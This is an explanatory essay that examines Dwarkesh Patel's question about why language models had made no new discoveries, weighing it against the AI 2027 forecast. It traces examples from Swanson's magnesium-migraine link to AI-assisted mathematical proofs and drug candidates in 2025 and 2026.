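# Dwarkesh Patel's question about AI and new discoveries, and the AI 2027 forecast

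## Patel's question and the forecast he put it to

Large language models (LLMs) are AI models that developers train first to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions and solve problems. The first stage teaches them much of what people have written. In 2023 Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers and executives, began asking why models that know so much had not made a single new discovery, meaning a true and useful result that nobody had already known or published. In April 2025 he put the question to Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027* with others. In that forecast, AI systems take over all AI research during 2027, from choosing ideas to running and judging experiments. Patel suggested that the lack of discoveries was a reason to expect this later than the forecast did.

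### The authors and the scenario

Kokotajlo worked as a researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and resigned in 2024. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left, even though he risked losing millions of dollars in equity. In 2021 he had written *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast of the next five years of AI. He got some things wrong, but more than a year before ChatGPT he anticipated both models that reason step by step in text and export controls on AI chips. He had meant the forecast to run further, but he told Patel that he deleted the last chapter because AI was starting to automate its own development in the story and he could no longer see what would follow.

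*AI 2027* is the sequel, produced by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo now directs. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, said in his post *Introducing AI 2027* that he had been volunteering part-time since October, mainly to rewrite the group's material as a readable story. Kokotajlo, Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month through a series of models from Agent-0 to Agent-4 and beyond. It has two endings, one in which the company races ahead and one in which it slows down. The forecast drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

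How firmly the authors held their dates matters for Patel's challenge. In November 2025, they added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for human-level AI and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for the first milestone was 2030. In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he recalled that the timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. The group's forecasts have since moved both later and earlier. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's old model had, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point. By November 2026, though, Kokotajlo was again expecting superintelligence in the following year, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

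### Milestones and multipliers

In the scenario, AI automates coding before it automates AI research as a whole. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divide the work of improving AI software into implementing experiments and selecting them. Implementation means writing, running and monitoring the code. They expect AI to master this first, because there is plenty of code to learn from and it is fairly easy to check whether a program works. Selection depends on a skill that is harder to train, research taste, which means choosing which questions and experiments are worth the effort and learning from the results.

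The first milestone is the superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding part of AI research better and faster than the best human engineers. The company must be able to run thirty times as many copies of it as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing budget, and each copy must finish coding tasks, on average, thirty times as fast as the company's best coder. The next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, meets the same standard for all AI research, including the choice of experiments. The third is the superintelligent AI researcher, which exceeds the best human researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the company's median researcher, measured on a logarithmic scale. The last is artificial superintelligence, which is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

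Each milestone has a progress multiplier, which is the number of months the company would need without AI to make the research progress it makes in one month with AI's help. The table compares the figures Kokotajlo gave from memory in Patel's April 2025 podcast episode, *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, with the written figures.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Multiplier on the podcast | Multiplier in the supplement | Time to the next milestone with human researchers only |
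|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | about 5 | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | about 25 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | hundreds, or perhaps 1,000 | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | not given | 2,000 | – |

The spoken and written figures agree for the first two milestones. For the third, the spoken figure of 1,000 is well above the written figure of 250. The multipliers in the story differ slightly from both sets, at 4 in March 2027, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September.

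These multipliers apply to algorithms only, meaning better methods for turning computing power into capable models. The authors attribute about half of recent AI progress to algorithms and the other half to growth in computing power, which AI researchers inside a data center cannot hurry along in the same way. So Kokotajlo told Patel that a multiplier of 5 for algorithms would mean about 2.5 for AI progress as a whole. (Strictly, half the progress at five times the speed and half at the normal speed averages out at 3, but nothing much hangs on the difference.)

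Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that human researchers alone, with a fixed stock of hardware, would need about 4 years, or 48 months, to get from the first milestone, a superhuman coder, to the second, a superhuman AI researcher. With a constant multiplier of 5, the same work would take 48 ÷ 5 = 9.6 months. With a multiplier of 25, it would take 48 ÷ 25 = 1.9 months. In the forecast, the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 as the work proceeds. If it rises by a steady percentage per unit of progress, the work takes a little under 5 months, which matches the forecast's gap from March to August 2027. The later gaps shrink in the same way, which is how the forecast fits more than a century of human research into the rest of the year.

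Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that the superhuman coder makes writing code about a hundred times faster. Research as a whole speeds up much less, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to decide what to try next. To estimate the overall speedup, they multiplied guesses for the separate gains, such as 1.5 to 3 for being able to put all the computing power into the most urgent project, and 1.2 to 2 for wasting less of it on bugs. The product was 5.8, and they settled on 5.

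The figure of 25 relies on small, informal surveys. From one of them, AI 2027 estimates that researchers working thirty times faster with the same computing power would make progress about 7 times as fast. It multiplies this by 3 for having thirty times as many workers and by 2.5 for every worker being as good as the best, then takes off roughly half because copies of one model share the same blind spots. This gives 26. Another method gave 417, which the forecasters set aside because it felt too high. They acknowledge how much of this is intuition, and their 80% interval for the last human-only gap, which has a median of 95 years, runs from 2.4 years to a million.

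### The question from 2023 to 2026

Patel first put his question in August 2023 to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the transcript of *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Patel says that the models have memorized more or less all of human knowledge and yet have not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He says that even a moderately intelligent person with that much in memory would notice that two things cause the same symptom and that there is a medical cure to be found. He means an unprompted connection, a link between known facts that a system notices without being given the problem that the link solves.

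Amodei agreed that the models had made no big scientific discoveries, though he thought they showed an ordinary kind of creativity. He attributed the lack of discoveries mainly to the models' skill, which was still too low but would rise as they grew. Patel's sharper point was that the models' advantage in knowledge should already show, even at a modest level of skill. Amodei said he did not really have an answer to that. He expected biology to be a promising field because discovery there depends more on knowing many things than it does in physics, and he believed the models were "just on the cusp" of putting such things together.

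Patel also posted the question on Twitter, and did so again in February 2025. Noah Carl, who wrote about the exchange in the magazine *Aporia*, noted that most of those who replied accepted the premise that LLMs had discovered nothing. Carl's own reply in February challenged that premise by citing a study in which AI produced 35 of the 40 best ideas for new products and MBA students at Wharton produced the other 5. He later judged this a poor answer, because Patel clearly meant scientific discoveries, not business ideas that might never work. The economist Alex Tabarrok reposted the question that same month in *Dwarkesh's Question*, on Marginal Revolution. In 2023 Tabarrok had joked that the models probably had made discoveries and "we just haven't asked them". By 2025 he thought this was less clear, and he repeated Patel's report that nobody had given a good answer.

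Patel raised the question on the podcast in April 2025, after a story about a senior AI researcher. AI tools saved the researcher four to eight hours a week in areas he knew well and about 24 hours in areas he did not. Kokotajlo thought this was because the models had read the whole internet and knew all the details. Patel asked why, in that case, they could not use this "enormous asymmetric advantage" to make even one discovery. This time he gave a real example, in which someone noticed that a lack of magnesium affects the brain in a way that resembles a migraine. Magnesium supplements, according to Patel, went on to cure many migraines.

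Patel returned to the question in November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), the essay where he announced that he now expected superintelligence by 2030. He recalls asking Amodei "only two years ago", but it was more than three. The essay links to the same interview, at the point where he asks the question, and in that interview the two men discuss Claude 2 and the models of 2023.

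### The challenge as an argument

Patel asked a question and never set out premises. The argument below is a reconstruction, so that each step can be tested separately.

1. LLMs hold most of the knowledge that people have written down.
2. A person who held that much knowledge would make new discoveries by connecting parts of it.
3. LLMs have made no new discoveries.
4. So LLMs lack some ability, apart from knowledge, that discovery needs.
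5. Automating AI research needs that ability.
6. So the dates in *AI 2027* are too early.

The first three steps stay close to Patel's words. If they are true, the fourth is the natural explanation, since a system that has the knowledge but makes no discoveries must lack something else. Tabarrok's joke illustrates a gap in this step, because a system might have the ability but never have had occasion to use it. Patel did not state the fifth step, but without it his question would have no bearing on the forecast. He suggested the sixth when Kokotajlo objected that it would be "really gnarly" to train a model to make scientific discoveries, answering, "Maybe that's why you should have longer timelines."

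The step from 5 to 6 is weaker than it looks, because a missing ability makes the dates too early only if it takes a long time to supply. Kokotajlo and Lifland had partly allowed for a missing ability. They gave a 30% chance that the gap between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher would be a scientific problem needing new methods, not just more engineering, and they guessed that human researchers would need about 5 years to solve it. With a multiplier of 5, superhuman coders would cut that to one year. So for Patel's challenge to move the forecast by much more than a year, the missing ability must be much harder to supply than they supposed, or superhuman coders must be much less useful, or the lack of the ability must delay the superhuman coder too.

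Patel himself pointed out that his argument supports high expectations of future AI as well as doubts about current AI. It assumes that a system with all this knowledge would make a great many discoveries if it also had general intelligence. Someone who accepts this and sees no discoveries can conclude that the general intelligence is missing. But they must also expect that, once an AI does gain general intelligence, it will draw on everything humans have written and make connections that no human could. Premise 2 thus supports both a later start and much faster progress afterwards.

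Kokotajlo welcomed the point. He told Patel that the scenario "does not really take that into account very much", and that it might therefore be underestimating the rate of progress. The calculation behind the multiplier of 25 includes factors for the AI researchers' speed, number and skill, and a deduction for their being so alike, but no factor for their having read everything.

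## Should a system that knows so much make discoveries?

According to Premise 2 of the argument, a person who knew most of what has ever been written would make discoveries by connecting it. Scott Alexander disputed this when Patel put the question to him in April 2025. He gave the example of *happy*, *hapless*, *happen* and *perhaps*, which all come from an old root meaning something like luck or occurrence. Fluent speakers know all four words, but hardly anyone notices the link unaided, even though it looks obvious in an etymological dictionary. Alexander attributed this to the difference between figuring out a connection and checking one that someone else has proposed. Checking can also go wrong, because many words look related but are not.

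This is a good example because ignorance cannot explain the failure: English speakers already know everything they need to make the connection, and they use that knowledge daily. If people still miss such connections, an LLM that misses them may not lack anything that people have.

Patel granted that nobody sees everything that follows from what they know, because of the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possible combinations of facts quickly grows too large to check. But he replied that people do sometimes find connections, citing magnesium as a treatment for migraine and the work of David Anthony, an archaeologist who used words for wheels to trace the origin of a family of languages spoken from Europe to India.

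### Magnesium and migraine

Don Swanson of the University of Chicago noticed the magnesium connection. He was a mathematician and information scientist, not a physician (Bekhuis, 2006, *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*). Swanson thought that specialization leaves discoveries unnoticed in published research. One group of researchers shows that A affects B, another shows that B affects C, and neither reads the other's work, so perhaps nobody has considered whether A affects C. He had already found one such case, linking fish oil to Raynaud's disease, a circulatory disorder. The second linked magnesium to migraine. He described it in a 1988 medical paper and then, for information scientists, in Swanson (1989), *A Second Example of Mutually Isolated Medical Literatures*.

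The A-B-C method works roughly as follows.

1. Choose a problem, C, such as migraine, and collect the titles of articles about it from MEDLINE, a large database of medical literature.
2. Look in those articles for intermediate factors, B, that seem to play a part in the problem. One for migraine is spreading depression, a wave of reduced electrical activity that moves across the surface of the brain.
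3. Search the separate literature on B for substances or conditions, A, that affect it. Magnesium can inhibit spreading depression.
4. Check that the literatures on A and C ignore each other, so that the link is likely to be new.
5. Read the articles and judge whether the chain from A through B to C makes biological sense. If it does, publish it as a hypothesis for medical researchers to test.

Swanson analyzed 65 articles on migraine and 63 on magnesium and found eleven such links. He called his search strategy trial and error. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) describes a later program called Arrowsmith, which compares the titles of two sets of articles and lists the words they share, leaving out about 5,000 uninformative ones. Someone who knows the subject well still has to decide which of the remaining words point to a real link.

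Others had linked magnesium to migraine before Swanson did. The unfinished article Swanson (2011), *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries*, describes these earlier reports, which he had also discussed in 1988. A 1967 pharmacology book contained six sentences on stopping migraine attacks with magnesium injections, and in 1973 a German doctor reported success with ten patients. Other researchers cited the German article only twice in the next fifteen years. After Swanson's paper, the German article and two other neglected reports received about 57 citations in ten years, and all but two of the citing articles also cited Swanson. So part of his achievement was to show how magnesium might work, which gave people a reason to take an existing finding seriously.

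Patel's statement that the supplements "cured a lot of migraines" is too strong. According to Swanson and Smalheiser, more than twelve research groups had reported by 1996 either low magnesium in migraine patients or improvement with supplements. But two placebo-controlled trials published that year in the same journal had conflicting results. *Prophylaxis of migraine with oral magnesium* (Peikert et al., 1996) reported a trial of 81 patients in which attack frequency fell by 41.6% with magnesium and 15.8% with the placebo. *Magnesium in the prophylaxis of migraine* (Pfaffenrath et al., 1996) reported a trial of a different magnesium salt at a slightly lower dose. The researchers stopped that trial early, after 69 patients, because ten people in each group had responded.

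The evidence is still mixed. In *Magnesium and Migraine*, Dominguez, Veronese and colleagues (2025) found eight reviews, three of which reported no clear benefit. Results were better for magnesium given by drip during an attack, with ten of twelve small trials favorable. Magnesium probably helps some patients, though it is not a cure. That is a useful result for a mathematician to have reached by reading.

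Swanson's case gives evidence both for and against premise 2. In Patel's favor, Swanson was an outsider who worked from published articles, and the reason he gave for the oversight, that specialists read only their own field, does not apply to an LLM that has learned from both fields. But Swanson had a theory that such pairs of literatures must exist, and he went looking for them with a method for narrowing the search. The connection did not occur to him simply because he knew both literatures.

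Later attempts to automate the search show how much the narrowing matters. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (2004) ranked everything that shared connections with migraine and placed magnesium 166th, or 458th with a more elaborate statistical measure. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* (2014) used a system that had learned from examples of useful links and filtered terms by type, and it ranked magnesium first. These systems all drew on medical abstracts and differed mainly in how they chose among the possible links. The 2014 result deserves some caution, though, because the developers knew which answer they hoped to see. Bekhuis had already complained that people in this field almost always tested their systems by repeating Swanson's early findings.

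### The words for wheels

Anthony's argument, in *The Horse, the Wheel, and Language* (2007), concerns the common ancestor of most European languages and many of those spoken in India. English *wheel*, Greek *kyklos* and Sanskrit *cakra* all descend from a single word. The differences between them follow the same regular sound changes as the rest of the vocabulary, which suggests that the languages inherited the word and did not borrow it from one another later. Wheeled vehicles are less than about 6,000 years old. Since people do not have a word for a thing they have never come across, the ancestral language must still have been in one piece when wheels arrived. (Patel also mentioned the shared word for *horse*, but that does not give a date, because people hunted wild horses long before anyone made a wheel.)

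Together with archaeological evidence, the date points to herders on the grasslands north of the Black and Caspian Seas. Genetic studies in 2015 then found that people related to one such group, the Yamnaya, had migrated into Europe on a large scale.

Much of what Patel presented as Anthony's discovery was older. Nineteenth-century linguists were already reconstructing the ancestral language and using its vocabulary to work out how and where its speakers had lived. In the 1950s, the archaeologist Marija Gimbutas argued that their homeland was on the grasslands. Anthony's main contribution was to combine the linguistic argument with detailed evidence about early wagons, horses and herding. The connection therefore came from several generations of specialists, rather than from one person with a good memory noticing that two things match.

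Alexander answered similarly, but did not go into the history. He thought Anthony was a genius who had thought about the subject for years and at some point probably heard some Indian and European words together. He said discovery seems to come from applying good heuristics, or rules of thumb, until there is "a lucky strike". He compared this with a chess engine, which cannot examine every sequence of moves and needs a way to pick out promising ones. He suggested that people's heuristics are so good that most ideas that reach consciousness could at least be true.

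A weaker form of Premise 2 still holds. A person who knew everything and also searched that knowledge well would make discoveries. The remaining question is how good the search has to be.

### The arithmetic of looking for connections

Swanson and Smalheiser used the term "combinatorial explosion" for the medical literature nearly thirty years before Patel's conversation with Alexander. Swanson later calculated that the 9,284 disease names and 32,726 substance names in MEDLINE's index terms make more than 300 million disease-substance pairs. He also took 18 substances and 47 diseases, nearly all chosen at random, and searched for articles from 1965 to 1987 that dealt with both members of a pair. He found none for 789 of the 846 pairs. So knowing that nobody has written about a pair is almost no help in finding a discovery, because this is true of nearly all pairs.

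Suppose, as an invented example, that a system knows a million facts and checks every pair of them for a discovery. There are 1,000,000 × 999,999 ÷ 2 pairs, or about 5 × 10¹¹. Suppose also that 500 of these pairs, or one in a billion, are real discoveries, and that the system's checker recognizes all of them but wrongly passes one in a thousand of the other pairs. The checker would then pass the 500 discoveries along with about 500 million false leads, a million for each discovery. If an expert needed ten minutes to dismiss each false lead, dismissing them all would take about 40,000 working years.

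More knowledge does not solve the problem. Doubling the facts to two million would quadruple the pairs, and even if discoveries also quadrupled, there would still be a million false leads for each one. A good heuristic helps a great deal. With the original one million facts, if it discards all but one in 10,000 of the bad pairs before they reach the checker, but also loses half the real discoveries, the system ends up with 250 discoveries and about 50,000 false leads, or 200 for each discovery. Repeated checking helps too. Even without the heuristic, three checks that each wrongly pass one bad pair in a thousand would cut the false leads to about 500 if their mistakes were independent. Three copies of the same model would do worse, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

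The numbers are made up, and real facts do not combine only in pairs, but the example shows how a system could know an enormous amount and still have made no discoveries. Easy, reliable checking matters as much as knowledge. In a verifiable domain, such as formal proof, a computer can do that checking, so hundreds of millions of false leads are only a nuisance. In medicine, each serious check is a clinical trial. The two magnesium trials of 1996 each followed patients for sixteen weeks and still had opposite results.

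### Explanations for the missing discoveries

Those who accepted that there were no discoveries differed over why. The simplest explanation is Amodei's, that the models were not yet skilled enough. He had no firm answer to the point about their advantage in knowledge, but he suggested in Patel's 2023 interview that a discovery may need both the connection and "a fairly high level of skill". If so, more knowledge cannot make up for too little skill, as Patel's question assumes it can. Below some level of skill, extra knowledge only gives the model more candidate ideas that it cannot tell apart. The worked example gives this some support, since with a million false leads for each discovery, a slightly better judge of ideas makes little difference and a much better one makes a large difference.

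Daniel Kokotajlo offered three explanations in Patel's 2025 conversation. One was that nobody had seriously tried to build a scaffold for making discoveries, meaning software that takes a model through a task in steps, with notes, tools and checks. Patel thought Google DeepMind had tried, and Kokotajlo agreed that it might have. Alexander described a possible scaffold for etymology. It would have a model compare every combination of words it knew, list those that sounded alike, and think harder whenever many words of the same type appeared on the list. He expected there to be too many combinations to work through unless the model had better heuristics.

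People may have neglected the idea. Swanson's method was available for decades before LLMs, yet Smalheiser (2017) wrote in *Rediscovering Don Swanson* that most scientists still did not know that tools for it existed.

Kokotajlo also suggested that the models might be too small, which is close to Amodei's explanation. He admitted that the increases in size so far had not been enough. He gave most weight to the remaining possibility, that nobody had trained models to make discoveries. Models first learn to predict existing text, which does not contain connections that nobody has made, so this training does little to reward the ability to find them. When an AI system cannot do something, Kokotajlo generally advises asking whether its training rewarded that ability.

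In *LLM Daydreaming*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern responded to Patel's question by pointing to two other differences between LLMs and human researchers. The first is that an LLM stops learning after training. Gwern compares it to a person who cannot form new memories, and knows of nobody with that condition who has produced a major new idea. The comparison leaves out notes, which a scaffold can supply, and it does not fit the magnesium case very well, because both halves of that connection were already in print. It fits work like Anthony's better, because each year of study shaped what he looked for in the next.

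The other difference is that LLMs do no background thinking. People have ideas in the shower about things they were not working on, and Gwern suspects that the brain is constantly trying out combinations of memories and bringing the interesting ones to attention. An LLM works only on what someone asks it. Gwern proposes a loop to fill the gap:

1. Sample two pieces of stored knowledge at random.
2. Have a model generate ideas about how they might be connected.
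3. Have a second model criticize the result, scoring it for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Store the ideas that score well, so that later rounds can combine them with others.

The loop relies on ideas being easier to judge than to produce. It only needs to combine two facts at a time, because a stored pair can later be combined with a third. Gwern guesses that the background work might cost up to 20 times as much as the ordinary work, but also suggests a factor of about 100 in the same passage. Few users would pay that for an occasional insight, so Gwern expects companies to run such systems mainly for research and to produce training data for cheaper models.

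The invented figures above suggest that the main difficulty would be false leads rather than the cost of generating ideas. If a company ran 20 random daydreams for each user question, it would reach a billion daydreams after 50 million questions and could expect one real discovery and a million false leads. Any false leads it stored would become raw material for more. Gwern sees this danger and asks whether ideas need outside review before the system saves them. Choosing more closely related pairs would reduce the waste, but Gwern suspects that the most distant connections may be the most valuable.

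The explanations are compatible with one another, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Where discoveries should appear if it is right | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Too little skill, or too small a model | In more capable general models, without special software | Continued improvement in models |
| No serious scaffold | In existing models, once someone builds the software | Ordinary engineering |
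| No training for the task | In models rewarded for discoveries, starting in verifiable domains | Training tasks with reliable checks |
| No learning after training | In models that keep learning over a long project | New training methods, or good enough notes |
| No background thinking | In systems that spend computing power on questions nobody asked | Money, and a reliable critic |

None of these explanations implies a lasting limit on LLMs. The first would become one if models stopped improving. The third could last a long time in fields where every check requires a slow experiment, but slow experiments hold back human researchers too. Kokotajlo added that people have often called a weakness of LLMs permanent, and new models have overcome it a year or two later. That is a good reason to distrust such claims, but it doesn't show which explanation is right or how soon this gap will close.

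Whether LLMs lack some ability that discovery needs, as step 4 claims, depends on which explanation is right. If they have too little skill or the wrong training, step 4 is true, at least of the models Patel was asking about. If they lack only a scaffold or time to daydream, step 4 is false and Tabarrok's joke was nearly right.

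## What counts as a new discovery, and what AI has found since

Premise 3, that LLMs had made no new discoveries, was false by April 2025 if one reads it literally. LLMs had produced a few new results by then, though small ones, and people disagreed about whether they deserved to be called discoveries. The disagreement came partly from using one word for four different achievements:

- Retrieval: finding a published result that people have forgotten.
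- Problem solving: answering a question that someone else has set.
- Unprompted connection: noticing a link that nobody asked for.
- Posing a question: coming up with a new question or theory that is worth pursuing.

Retrieval can be valuable, but unlike the other three, it cannot produce a new discovery, because somebody already knew the result. Patel's examples are closest to unprompted connection, so a model could solve many problems without giving him what he asked for.

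### Hard cases

FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, found a new mathematical result in December 2023, four months after Patel first put his question to Dario Amodei. The result was on the cap set problem, which is to find the most points one can choose from a grid without any three lying on a line. (Lines that leave one side of the grid come back in at the other.) For a grid with eight dimensions and three positions along each, the largest known set had 496 points. FunSearch had an LLM write short programs to build such sets, ran and scored each program, and gave the best ones back to the LLM to improve. After millions of attempts, a few programs built sets of 512 points, which a computer can easily check. But people chose the problem, and ordinary software, not the LLM, scored the programs.

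In early 2025 the AI researcher Cole Wyeth nevertheless wrote that LLMs had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, asked readers for counterexamples and offered a rumor about a chemist who could not get one step of a synthesis to work. An LLM reportedly explained the problem and suggested a change that fixed it, and the chemist could not find the idea anywhere online. When someone raised FunSearch, another reader objected that the LLM was only one part of a larger system, which stopped producing theorems once its engineers moved on. Wyeth would count a proof of any open conjecture that nobody had invented for the purpose, but the standard he had in mind was "conceptual knowledge production".

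In another example from that discussion, LLMs helping with a mathematics paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez proposed an interesting conjecture and later found a more elegant proof of it than the human one. They also wrote many wrong proofs, which the mathematicians had to sort through. One reader thought people and models shared the credit in such cases. The reader argued that if people take all the credit until a model can do everything alone, the model's eventual success will look like a sudden jump.

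Readers also discussed Google's AI co-scientist, a system of LLMs that proposes and ranks hypotheses. When asked about a puzzle in bacterial genetics, it gave five hypotheses, one of which José Penadés's team had already confirmed but not published. Skeptics noted that one of five guesses may well look right to someone who knows the answer. The team had published a related finding and apparently given it to the system. The system therefore solved the problem with a strong hint, and its answer was new only to people outside the laboratory.

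The clearest case of mistaking retrieval for discovery came in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the problems Paul Erdős left behind. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website tracking these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the answers, and Weil deleted his post. Finding those papers was still useful, much like Swanson's finding of the neglected German report on magnesium. Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, later ran a Google model on 700 problems that the site listed as open. They settled 13 of them, 8 by finding existing solutions and 5 with apparently new ones.

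### From matrices to fluid flow

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, the month after Patel's conversation with Kokotajlo and Alexander. It works like FunSearch, but its LLMs can revise much longer programs. On more than 50 mathematical problems that people chose, it matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. One new method multiplies two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, while Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. Anyone can check the new method by multiplying out its formulas.

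The unit distance conjecture was a harder test. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample. Bloom had put the conjecture on his list of the ten most important Erdős problems only a month earlier, according to *How much has discovery accelerated?*, an August 2026 study by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, noted that the model used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but he thought no human should get credit for the solution itself.

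In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for fluid flow allow a smooth flow to break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the announcement started a dispute about credit. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a rival proof, and they announced a stronger result on 20 November. Two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had spent several years constructing flows that break down under an outside force. Alpöge and Buckmaster's work on related equations had started from their ideas, so in that case, at least, the basic strategy came from people.

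All of these are problem solving, since the questions were already well known. But the model's share of the ideas varied.

### Three results about the Riemann hypothesis

AI produced three results related to the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, and only the last proved it. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, these points all lie on a single line. If so, the number of primes below any given number is always close to a standard estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

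METR's study calls the August result "Anthropic's Riemann result". Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematics to the model. Claude did not prove the hypothesis but made significant progress on a related problem, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*. Anthropic described the result as an unintended by-product of the request. Two of its mathematicians examined the work, and Claude and another employee translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This case comes closer to an unprompted discovery than most, because nobody had asked for that theorem.

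In October, OpenAI's AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that rules out zeros in part of the region where they might lie. Human experts had worked through the proof by the time Quanta Magazine published *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

Alpöge released the proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), it derives from Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had used to prove a similar statement about curves over finite number systems. That method limits the number of points on a curve by building a polynomial that has a zero repeated several times at each point. Roughly, a polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If it has a zero repeated m times at each of N points, then N × m ≤ D, so there are at most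 D ÷ m points.

Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing several times. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, which was to imitate this vanishing with a chain of theta lifts. Theta lifts carry functions from one group of symmetries to another. Claude joined a counting method to a tool from a different part of number theory. This resembles what Patel asked for, except that the problem was 167 years old and Alpöge had directed Claude to work on it.

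He did more than point. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, before Claude made its suggestion late in the argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a contrast between his months of expert guidance and OpenAI's mass release of results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. (Torres puts that release at 377 results, while Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, counts 706.)

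The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the accepted statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written proof checkers accepted the proof. It is certainly a new discovery, but nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain it from beginning to end, and a prose version was more than 250,000 pages long.

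### Proposed treatments

Patel's own example was a cure, and there is much less evidence of AI discoveries of that kind. By February 2025, Google's co-scientist had suggested existing drugs for acute myeloid leukemia, and some slowed the growth of leukemia cells in the laboratory. It also suggested targets for treating liver scarring. Researchers tested drugs against these targets on small clusters of human liver tissue, and vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, reduced the scarring.

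In May 2025 the nonprofit FutureHouse presented Robin, a system of LLM agents that reads papers, proposes experiments and analyzes the results. FutureHouse chose the disease, dry macular degeneration, which damages central vision. Robin suggested helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and picked drugs that might do this. People ran the experiments, and Robin's best candidate, ripasudil, worked in cultured cells. Doctors in Japan already use ripasudil for glaucoma. Of the LLM results here, this one is the most like the link between magnesium and migraine, because it connects a known substance with a disease it was not used for.

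The AI-designed drug rentosertib has been tested in patients, though its developer, Insilico Medicine, mainly used specialized models rather than a general LLM. The company used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein involved in lung scarring, and to design the molecule. In a twelve-week trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, average lung capacity rose by 98 milliliters at the highest dose and fell by 20 milliliters with a placebo. The groups were small, and the trial mainly tested safety.

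The lack of a cure found by an LLM is weak evidence that LLMs can't find one. Eight years after Swanson proposed magnesium for migraine, trials of it were still producing conflicting results. A cure that an LLM proposed in 2025 could easily work and have no trial results yet.

### Has discovery sped up?

Any collection of individual discoveries has selection bias. Companies announce successes more readily than failures, and they choose which problems to try. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known answer for about one problem in five, but the Google model that Feng and colleagues tested found apparently new solutions to only 5 of 700 problems. Someone who read only about the successes could not tell these two rates apart. Such a collection can also understate what AI has found, because researchers may not mention AI's help and companies may keep useful discoveries secret.

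METR tried to avoid the problem by measuring whether discovery as a whole had accelerated. It counted any advance in public knowledge, including faster software, whether or not anyone credited AI. AI agents gathered records going back years, and METR looked for a change in slope around January 2026. It warns that the data probably still contain mistakes.

The sharpest rise was in software flaws that attackers might exploit. The table gives four of METR's series, covering two widely used pieces of internet software (cURL and OpenSSL), a browser and Microsoft's products. The annual rates assume that flaws keep appearing at the same pace for the rest of 2026.

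| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Annual rate compared with 2025 | 2026 flaws credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

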